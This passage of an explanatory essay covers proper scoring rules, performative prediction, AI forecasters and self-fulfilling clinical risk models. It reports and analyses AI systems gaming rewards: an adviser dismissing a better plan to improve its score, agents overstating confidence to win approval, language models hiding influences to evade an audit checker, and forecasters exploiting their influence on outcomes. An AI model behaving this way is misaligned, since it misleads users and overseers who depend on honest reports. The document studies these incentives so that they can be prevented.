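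Chen and colleagues prove that a rule can strictly reward honesty about every action only if the user gives every action a positive chance. The user must therefore sometimes take an action that looks worse. Making this rarer increases the possible penalties, as the example shows:

| Chance of taking the worse-looking plan | User's overall success rate | Score if the user tries plan B and it succeeds |
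|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | −5.6 |
| 1% | 49.75% | −56 |
| 0.1% | 49.975% | −563 |

The possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. During training, these rare, extreme scores make the reward very noisy, and Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. People also may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices, and they often can't commit to taking an action that is bad enough. An engineer can't toss a coin to decide whether to use a bridge design that is expected to collapse, though a programmer could choose between two bug fixes that way.

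*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes forecasting observable stand-ins for each action's results instead of the results themselves. The user can then always take the action that looks best, because the choice no longer affects the forecaster's score. However, the usefulness of the advice depends on how well the stand-ins reflect the actual results.

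### Paying the adviser by results

Oesterheld and Conitzer instead give the adviser a share in the user's result. If the adviser gets one point when the chosen plan succeeds, recommending plan A earns 0.5 points on average and recommending plan B earns 0.25. Boeken and colleagues' third theorem confirms that honest advice is then a best strategy, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But the adviser earns the same 0.5 points on average whether it states 50% or 99% for plan A, so the stated probability may be meaningless.

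Oesterheld and Conitzer also get an honest estimate by letting the adviser buy shares at a rising price. The adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay, so the number of shares it buys shows how well it expects the plan to do.

The RLCR reward described earlier turns out to be a scheme of this kind. One point for success plus the Brier score is

y − (c − y)² = 2cy − c²,

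since y² = y when y is 0 or 1. Stating c is therefore like buying 2c shares, each worth one point if the plan succeeds, for a total price of c². As with single answers, the adviser does best by recommending the plan most likely to succeed and stating its true probability.

The Brier score alone amounts to giving the adviser 2c − 1 shares, which is negative when c is below 50%. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule for advice can never give the adviser a negative number of shares.

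They also prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected value to the user, but not about other features of its outcome. Suppose one plan is certain to deliver half of what the user wants, while another delivers all of it or nothing with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 0.5, so the adviser has no strict incentive to reveal which kind of plan it is recommending. Any extra reward for describing the outcomes accurately would favour plans with predictable outcomes.

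Boeken and colleagues' fourth theorem avoids this limit by also assuming the user knows that the expected results of any two plans differ by more than some amount Δ. Results and scores are both scaled from 0 to 1, and the adviser's reward is the result plus Δ times a strictly proper score. Steering the user to a worse plan then lowers the expected result by more than Δ and raises the score part of the reward by at most Δ. In the example, the plans differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With the Brier score rescaled by adding 1, the adviser's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 for honest advice and about 0.41 for steering the user to plan B.

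A user rarely knows in advance how far apart the plans are, and a cautious choice of Δ leaves little reward for accuracy. If Δ is 0.01, misstating a probability by 10 percentage points lowers the adviser's expected score by only 0.0001 points. The forecasts for rejected plans are also less reliable than the forecast for the recommended one. Boeken and colleagues show that no scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts for rejected plans when the user always picks the plan with the best forecast.

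Rewarding an adviser for results also requires a measure of what the user wants, which Hudson notes is often hard to specify. The adviser might even change what the user wants, or make the user less able to report the result honestly.

The adviser may influence the judge as well. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should affect the decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's payment. Suppose the payment ranges from 0 to 1, and the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the judge's verdicts by at most 5 percentage points. Under Della Penna's bound, this influence reduces the payment advantage of honest advice over dishonest advice by at most 0.1 points. That advantage is 0.25 points in Othman and Sandholm's example when the adviser is paid by results, so honest advice would still pay more.

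### A language model that recommends a plan

Suppose a programmer asks a language model how to move a database to a new server. The model recommends one plan, gives it a 70% chance of working and explains why the alternatives are worse. If a developer trains the model with a Brier score on the recommended plan, the model can gain by dismissing a better but less predictable alternative. Training could then reinforce the dismissal as well as the stated probability. This is an inference from the theory, which also suggests that giving the model an extra full point when the plan succeeds would remove the incentive, provided that the user cares only about success and the model can't influence whoever judges the outcome.

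The developer also has to decide how to score advice that the user rejects. If rejected advice gets a 0, which is the best possible Brier score, a model scored only by the Brier score would do best by giving advice that nobody follows.

Models may also get a separate reward for having their plans approved, which gives them a reason to overstate their confidence. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that receives a proper score plus a fixed benefit from approval. In this model, the agent loses points for inaccurate forecasts whether or not the user approves the plan. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 Brier points and the user approves every plan whose stated chance of success is at least 60%. An agent whose plan has a 45% chance of success gains by stating 60%, since the overstatement lowers its expected score by only 0.0225 points.

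Lovén and Tarkoma show that the user can allow for this by raising the approval threshold. If the user wants plans with a true chance of success above 60%, the threshold should be 80%, because exaggerating by 20 points lowers the agent's expected score by exactly the 0.04 points that approval is worth to it. Agents whose plans have a 60% to 80% chance then state 80%, and agents with worse plans gain nothing by exaggerating enough to reach it. The user approves the right plans but can't take a stated 80% literally. To set the threshold, the user also has to know how much approval is worth to the agent.

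Hudson tested the basic incentive with small neural networks. The networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated user chose an action at random, favouring those with better predicted outcomes. Training used the log score and accounted for how each forecast would change the user's choice. Forecasts became more accurate for the actions the user chose, but accuracy averaged equally over all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, while the user's benefit levelled off. This result fits the theory that randomness alone is not enough, because every action had some chance of being chosen but the scores were not divided by these chances. Hudson proposes making forecasters compete, while Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring an estimate of the forecast's error without the predictability term.

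The closest test on language models concerns explanations instead of plans. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models report which parts of a question had influenced their answers. A checker could verify only some of these reports, which it did by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed. When the checker concentrated on the parts a model called important, the model could avoid being checked by calling nothing important.

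Avoiding checks improved the score because even an honest report lost points to random error in the checker's estimate. When the scoring was explained, the models switched almost every time between hiding influences and reporting them, depending on which scored better. These results show that language models can follow such an incentive when it is explained to them, but not that training would teach them to mislead users about plans. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to give every part some chance of being checked regardless of the report, much like trying rejected plans at random.

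A wrong forecast for a rejected plan may also be an honest mistake. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) runs simulated worlds with and without a change, such as a new form of government, so researchers can check forecasts for both cases. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were much less accurate when it had to account for the change of government. Adding a dummy condition that changed nothing had almost no effect on accuracy, so the wording of the question was probably not the cause.

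None of these experiments trained a language model to recommend plans to users who then followed them. Software tasks would make this test fairly easy, because researchers can run every plan on a separate copy of the system. They could train one model with the Brier score on the recommended plan alone, and another with the same score plus a point if the plan succeeds. If the theory is right, the first model should understate the chances of good but uncertain plans more often than the second, especially when the two best plans' chances of success add up to less than 100%.

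## A forecaster trained on settled questions and then put to use

A model learns to exploit its influence on events only if something in its training favours doing so. Developers mostly train forecasting models on questions that are already settled, so nothing the model writes can change the answer. Once people read the forecasts, they can affect what happens, and if the developer then trains the model on the outcomes, that training may favour exploiting this influence.

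### Training on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date when it was still open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote its reasoning and a probability, and was rewarded according to the Brier score. McCarthy's assumption holds here because every event was over before training began.

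The main danger in this kind of training is that answers leak to the model. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in date order, because a model that saw a question again would already have learned the outcome. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was settled, and the researchers removed questions whose headlines gave away later events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, warns that settled questions may also appear in a model's original training text, and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training.

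In a larger run, Turtel and colleagues added 100,000 automatically generated questions. This improved the model's forecasts but left them well short of the market price:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | −0.151 | 0.043 |

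More recent systems also learn to look for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes an agent trained on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, with the market price hidden so that it could not copy the crowd. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions that were still open. Each evening, three small models searched the web and forecast the next day's events, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The training program looked up the results a day later and updated the models. Over eight days, the models' accuracy and calibration generally improved. Although the events had not yet happened, the models had no obvious way to influence them, because they could only search the web and the program stored their forecasts without publishing them.

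AI forecasters are now close to the best human ones. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about another benchmark, which compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

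People can also read these forecasts before the events happen. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI systems alongside those of human experts. One system comes from Mantic, a company that helped train a 120-billion-parameter model with a Brier reward on about 10,000 settled questions, according to Han and colleagues. Publishing a forecast can't affect outcomes such as the temperature in Dallas, but it might affect what a politician does.

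### Overconfidence when the outcome is fixed

Even with settled questions and a proper scoring rule, training can produce dishonest forecasts if the algorithm distorts the score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, makes forecasts overconfident. GRPO has the model make several forecasts for the same question and scores them all against the same outcome. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and this division causes the overconfidence.

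Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point improves the Brier score by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it does not. The event happens 70% of the time, so on average the gains and losses cancel out, as they should when the forecast matches the true probability.

But the group's scores are also more spread out when the event does not happen, by the same ratio of 14 to 6. Dividing by the spread therefore makes the gain and the loss equal. Since the event happens more often than not, the higher forecast now does better on average. The same is true at 80% and at 90%, so training keeps pushing the forecast towards 100%. For events with a probability below 50%, it pushes the forecast towards zero.

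Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a very simple model and 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. After training with GRPO, the model predicted 99%, the highest number allowed, for every category with a true probability above 50%, and 1% for every category below. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells. They compared GRPO with a version that leaves out the division and with two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO.

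| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | AUROC, artificial questions | Calibration error, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four algorithms were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem. These experiments used the log score. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the Brier score leads to the same bias but did not train a model with it.

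Turtel and colleagues did use the Brier score and saw the same tendency. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One forecast gave exactly zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Some events do warrant extreme forecasts, so these shares alone don't measure calibration, but they fit Bereket and Leskovec's explanation.

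*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests stopping training early to avoid extreme forecasts. Removing the division deals with the cause instead, and in the gene experiments the forecasts were still well calibrated after 15 passes through the data.

Training on rankings has a similar weakness in theory. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a method in which a model makes several forecasts for a settled question and learns to prefer those closer to the outcome. If an event has a 70% chance, the higher of two forecasts is preferred 70% of the time, even when the lower one is closer to 70%. The ranking leaves out how much worse a confident mistake is than a cautious one, which a proper scoring rule measures.

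### Two ways to learn from published forecasts

Now suppose the developer publishes the model's forecasts and uses the results for further training. With the linear reaction from the section on published forecasts, stating c makes the true probability f(c) = 0.56 + 0.2c. The only honest forecast is 70%, but the forecast with the best average score is about 77%.

The developer could record what happened and fit a new model to the records. If the old model's forecast was 50%, the event happened 66% of the time, so the new model learns to forecast 66%. When the developer publishes that forecast, the event happens 69.2% of the time, and the next model forecasts 69.2%. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 70%. The fitting never accounts for the fact that a different forecast would have led to different outcomes.

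Alternatively, the developer could use reinforcement learning on live outcomes. The model states 70% for some events and 77% for similar ones, and each forecast influences its own event. The forecasts of 77% are less accurate but score slightly better on average, so training reinforces them, regardless of why they scored better.

The slope of the expected score shows the difference between the two methods:

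−2(c − f(c)) + α(2c − 1),

where α is the slope of f, here 0.2. Fitting recorded outcomes uses only the first term, which is zero at the honest forecast. Reinforcement learning on live outcomes adds the second term, which comes from the forecast's influence. At 70% it equals 0.08, so the forecast keeps rising. The table shows both methods starting from 50%, with updates of the same size and no random error:

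| Round | Fitting recorded outcomes | Reinforcement learning on live outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| 3 | 69.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Eventually | 70.0% | 76.7% |

Training as in the first column approaches the performatively stable forecast, and training as in the second column approaches the performatively optimal one. The difference is whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome during training. Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning on settled questions, where the forecast could not change the outcome, so their method also has no second term.

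When the influence is weak, random variation could hide the second term for a long time. The scores for 70% and 77% differ by only 0.0027 points on average, while the score of a single forecast typically varies by about 0.2. A direct comparison would need about 50,000 forecasts at each probability for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If α were 0.6, so that certainty scored best, about 70 forecasts at each probability would be enough.

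In training, Han and colleagues scored four forecasts for each question against the same outcome and subtracted the group's average from each score. Even if someone had published one of the forecasts, the resulting change in predictability would have affected all four scores equally, so the subtraction would have removed it. A published forecast could still gain by moving the probability away from the other three. In the linear example, with the others at 70%, this works only if α is above one half.

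### When retraining converges

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms "performatively stable" and "performatively optimal". It proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty for errors is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and outcomes do not react too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these three conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

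Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, state the condition as εβ < γ, where ε is how strongly outcomes react to the model, β is how quickly the slope of the penalty can change, and γ is the penalty's minimum curvature. For a single probability and the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that the slope of f stays between −L and L for some L below 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by at most L.

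When people react too strongly to a forecast, retraining can fail to settle. In the Covid example, policymakers impose distancing whenever the forecast is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 100% therefore leads to no outbreak, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. Policymakers then do nothing, the outbreak happens, and the next model forecasts 100% again. This can happen even when an honest forecast exists. In the gradual version of the example, the honest forecast is 50%, but a model that starts at 51% soon alternates between 0% and 100%.

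Smaller updates solve the problem in this case. If each new forecast moves only a tenth of the way towards the latest observed frequency, the forecasts settle at 50%. Repeated gradient descent is a method of this kind. It takes one small step at a time towards the current outcomes instead of fitting them completely, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it converges. They also show that a prediction market's equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price, since no single trader then gains much by influencing the event.

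In the bank example, which has three honest forecasts, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%.

With real data, each round also adds random error, and the next round inherits some of it because the published forecast affects the new outcomes. This inherited error raises the long-run variance of the forecast by only 4% in the linear example, but would make it about five times as large if the slope were 0.9. Gao and colleagues found that ignoring inherited error can make confidence intervals much too narrow, even after repeated retraining.

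Researchers disagree about whether to aim for optimal or stable forecasts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, say the optimal model is typically more desirable because it has the lowest expected error once its influence on outcomes is counted. They add that it is usually much harder to find, because a developer has to know how outcomes would change under every possible model. To check that a model is stable, a developer needs only the outcomes it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because they are honest.

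The choice depends on what the prediction is for. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Such a bank could reduce its prediction error by charging doubtful borrowers so much interest that they would almost certainly default, but few people would call the resulting model better.

### The missing gradient

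Hudson lists four ways in which a model might come to exploit its influence on the outcome, even though ordinary training appears safe from this problem. Ordinary training adjusts a model by following a gradient, a calculation of how small changes to the model would change its score. If that calculation treats the outcome as given, it contains no term for the model's influence, an objection Hudson also raises.

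A model might search internally, comparing several possible forecasts and choosing the one it predicts will score best, either because its developers built in that step or because training produced it. Such a model would state 70% for a settled question with a true probability of 70%. If it accurately predicted how readers would react to a published forecast, the same procedure would lead it to state 77% in the linear example.

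The way a model generalises from its training to new situations also matters. On settled questions, a model that simply reports its belief and a model that searches for the best-scoring forecast give identical answers, so training can't favour either one. They differ only after people start reading the forecasts, and even then, a model that never needed to predict readers' reactions may not have learned to take them into account. Both kinds of model can therefore do well on settled questions, but we can't conclude from this which kind is more likely.

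Hudson also points out that developers might build powerful models without gradients, in which case the objection does not apply. The remaining route is selection between whole models. A company might run several forecasters and keep the one with the best record, or customers might move to the most accurate service. If each forecaster influences its own set of events, this selection rewards influence even when no gradient does.

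Hudson's experiments in the previous section do not test these routes, because their training included the effect of each forecast on the simulated user's choice.

### Early evidence on selection

Selection between models has some experimental support. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learner could improve its future score by changing its environment. In one test, the learner repeatedly forecast two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. If it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a forecast added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but allowed a smaller error in the next.

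Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent forecast zero, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the false forecast, even though the scoring formula was the same and each learner still followed a gradient that ignored its influence. Learners that happened to make their own future easier to predict scored better, so the selection step copied them.

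The problem also arose without selection. In a second test, cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers wanted the learner to maximize only its immediate reward and therefore never cooperate. But with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner tended to repeat its previous action, so it was often cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated the round before, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current action. A correlation in the data can therefore be enough to give a learner an incentive that its designers meant to exclude.

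Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which articles people would click on. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and more. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing one copy went to the next learner to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work well for the recommender.

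These were simple learners in environments that the researchers designed to make influence possible, so we can't infer from the results how often language models would learn the same behaviour. Gao and colleagues study a more current case, a language-model system in which a router determines which responses the system samples and then learns from the results. The router therefore shapes its own training data, but their experiment measures statistical uncertainty and doesn't test whether the router comes to favour predictable outcomes.

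GRPO can make a model overconfident even on settled questions, so overconfident published forecasts would not by themselves show that the model had learned to exploit its influence. A developer could check by comparing published forecasts with private ones on similar questions. Overconfidence caused by GRPO should appear in both, while a model that deliberately uses its influence should overstate only the published ones. The comparison is less conclusive if the model has learned to overstate out of habit, because it could then overstate its private forecasts too.

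## A medical risk estimate that changes the treatment

Doctors already act on forecasts, and their actions can change the outcomes that were predicted. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from data such as age, past diagnoses and test results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two uses of these models. If a model forecasts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. But staff may also withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies.

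Developers fit most of these models to past records and do not reward them for influencing anyone, so the harm described here can occur without a dishonest forecaster.

### How a low survival estimate comes true

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they get low estimates and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

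The example has no survival rates, so suppose that the two groups are equally large, that the centre treats only patients with an estimate above 50%, and that radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours:

| Tumour | Model's estimate | Survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survival after the centre adopts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
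| Average | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Out of every 1,000 patients, 100 fewer survive for six months. Yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups now differ more. Its average Brier score also improves, from −0.24 to −0.22. The estimate for fast-growing tumours is now wrong by 20 percentage points, but these patients' deaths have become more predictable, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it.

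A calibration chart, which plots stated probabilities against observed frequencies, would show that error. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent patients. The new model's estimates are 60% and 20%. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score improves again, to −0.20, but the centre still withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit.

The estimate of 20% is now honest in the sense used here, because it is a fixed point. It is also the only honest estimate for this group, since stating 40% leads the centre to withhold treatment, which makes 40% false. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score would also choose 20%, because it scores −0.16, while an estimate high enough to bring back the treatment scores about −0.25 at best.

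A conditional forecast would have prevented the mistake by giving 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that make such forecasts, but to build them, developers need either large randomised trials or records that include every factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

### When an accurate model does harm

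Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with one yes-or-no fact about each patient, such as whether the tumour grows fast. Before doctors have the model, they treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose risk estimate is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, a model harms a group if it leads doctors to stop a treatment that was helping that group, or start one that hurts it. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC does not fall after doctors start using it. This is guaranteed if treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group. The radiotherapy model is both harmful and self-fulfilling. Neither definition includes the model's accuracy on past patients, so good validation results do not guarantee that using the model will help. In simulations, harmful models sometimes gained more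 than 0.1 in AUROC, even without extreme treatment effects.

A falling AUROC can be good news. Suppose that doctors start giving a preventive drug to patients with a high estimated risk of a heart attack. If the drug works, these patients become more like everyone else and the model separates the groups less well. Under the paper's assumptions, the meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom doctors treated before:

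| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In the first row, patients with a good outlook get the same treatment as before, so their outcomes do not change. A higher AUROC must then mean the other patients are doing worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments and do not recommend it for evaluating new ones.

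Their calibration result is stricter. If a model is calibrated on past patients and doctors then use it to decide whom to treat, it can stay calibrated only if, in both the treated and untreated groups, the treatment is the same as before or makes no difference to the outcome. The two groups get different estimates, so calibration requires each estimate to match its group's outcome rate. If the same estimates are correct before and after doctors start using the model, the outcome rates have not changed.

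Van Amsterdam and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a model calibrated at both times is useless for treatment decisions. Such a model could lead doctors to stop an ineffective treatment, which would spare patients its side effects without changing their survival. The theorem also applies only if the model stays the same. A developer who retrains after each change, as in the radiotherapy example, can have a calibrated model at every stage while patients do worse.

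### Two hospitals with the same chart

Suppose that two hospitals use models that give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, and that neither hospital gives these patients radiotherapy. At the first hospital, 20% would survive with or without radiotherapy. At the second, 40% would survive with it and 20% without it, so the model's estimate contributes to some of the deaths by leading doctors to withhold treatment. Both hospitals observe 20% survival, so their calibration charts are identical, and data from more patients would not reveal the difference.

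The hospitals differ in what would have happened under a treatment nobody gave. Comparing survival before and after the model was introduced helps only a little, because van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies and general trends in outcomes may have changed at the same time.

### Evidence from cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem with patients who remain in a coma after their heart has been restarted. Many of these patients die after doctors, expecting a poor recovery, withdraw life support. Nobody can then find out whether those patients would have woken up.

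In *Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2023), De-Arteaga and Elmer review how machine learning can make this worse. A model trained on hospital records can learn doctors' pessimism as if it were a fact about the disease, because the records often leave out the treatment decisions that shaped the outcome. The doctors' pessimism and the model's forecasts can then reinforce each other. A model's mistakes can also start new self-fulfilling prophecies, and medical progress can turn a correct forecast into one. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to a group with low estimated survival, it may never notice that better technology would now save some of them.

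In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 had died after the withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. At least three experts reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital if treatment had continued.

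| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Share of the 1,431 deaths |
|---|---|
| All below 1% | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, others at least 1% | 47.9% |
| All at least 1% | 15.9% |

In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. Most estimates were still very low, and only 14.2% of cases had any estimate of 10% or higher. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and nobody can check their estimates, so the study can't establish how many patients would have recovered. It does show that experts often disagree about deaths that a prediction model would record simply as bad outcomes.

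A developer could give less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts may have influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. The developer could also learn from patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor forecast, but doctors don't choose those patients at random, and the patients may have been more likely to recover from the start.

### Withholding the forecast at random

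A randomised test can measure the forecast's influence. The model makes a forecast for every patient, but the hospital hides it from doctors in a random share of cases. Because the groups are random, any difference in outcomes beyond random variation comes from showing the forecast. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses this design mainly as a source of data for retraining, but notes that it also measures the model's effect.

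Suppose that doctors at the second hospital go back to giving radiotherapy when they can't see the estimate. Among patients with an estimate of 20%, 40% then survive if the estimate is hidden from their doctors, compared with 20% if their doctors see it. At the first hospital, 20% survive either way. With about 40 patients in each group, a difference of 20 points would be twice its standard error.

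*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. Doctors received warnings about high-risk patients in one group but not in the other. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. Among high-risk patients, the warnings reduced the death rate by about 31%, and those whose doctors were warned also received more intensive care.

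The warnings helped patients avoid some of the outcomes the model predicted. A developer who looked only at patients whose doctors saw the warnings could therefore conclude that the model overstated the risk. The trial also shows that testing for this effect can require many patients, since a difference of 0.7 points reaches twice its standard error only with about 6,200 patients in each group.

The test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the groups. In *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) gave 32 general practices in Wales, in random order, a model that forecast emergency hospital admissions. The aim was to help doctors prevent admissions, but across 230,099 patients, admissions rose by about 1%. Staff also received training, and practices were paid to start reviewing high-risk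 patients, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the forecasts themselves.

Doctors may also come to believe from the model that fast-growing tumours are hopeless, and withhold radiotherapy even when they can't see the estimate. Both groups would then have 20% survival, and the test would not detect the harm. It would also miss a self-fulfilling prophecy that began with the doctors' own pessimism, since hiding the model's estimate leaves that pessimism in place. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise caregivers instead of patients, so that some use the model and others do not. Doctors are then less likely to carry lessons from one group to the other.

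### When withholding is acceptable

Whether a hospital may hide a forecast depends on what could happen to the patient without it. Chislett and colleagues compare two models. SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency admission in Scotland over the next year. Family doctors consider it along with much else, so withholding it would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hiding its alerts could delay urgent treatment, and Chislett and colleagues consider hiding them a gross violation of research ethics even if patients consent.

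Asking for consent also weakens the test, because volunteers may differ from other patients. Randomising whole hospitals or regions gives patients in the same place the same care, but care then differs between places. Hiding a forecast is also harder to justify if the hospital already knows that the forecast helps patients.

To test their own pessimism, doctors would have to continue life support for some patients they expect to die, rather than just hide a risk estimate. According to Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication*, clinicians regard self-fulfilling prophecies as unavoidable, because otherwise some patients would stay alive in conditions they would never have accepted.

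### A diagnostic agent with a confidence reward

Language models that give clinical advice can influence what they forecast in the same way, but it matters whether they forecast a diagnosis or an outcome. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) describes a system trained on the records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. One agent names the most likely disease and states its confidence from 0 to 10. A second agent either orders another test or gives a final diagnosis. The first agent is scored with a log scoring rule, based on its confidence and whether the disease it named matches the recorded one. The second agent gains points for a correct final diagnosis and loses them for ordering expensive tests.

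The choice of tests can't change the disease in this experiment, because every patient's diagnosis was already in the records and ordering a test only reveals a stored result. Tests do change the probability that the next hypothesis is right, but only by adding information, like the experiments of McCarthy's weatherman. The agent that orders tests gets no points for the confidence score, but the two agents share the same underlying model, so training one affects the other.

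The system does control the scored event in another way, because it chooses which disease to name, so the log score alone would encourage confidence reward hacking. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained the first agent directly on the correct diagnoses, which discourages such hacking. The share of its hypotheses that were correct rose from 75.7% to 81.9%, while its calibration error fell from 0.069 to 0.037. These results show no sign that the agent learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

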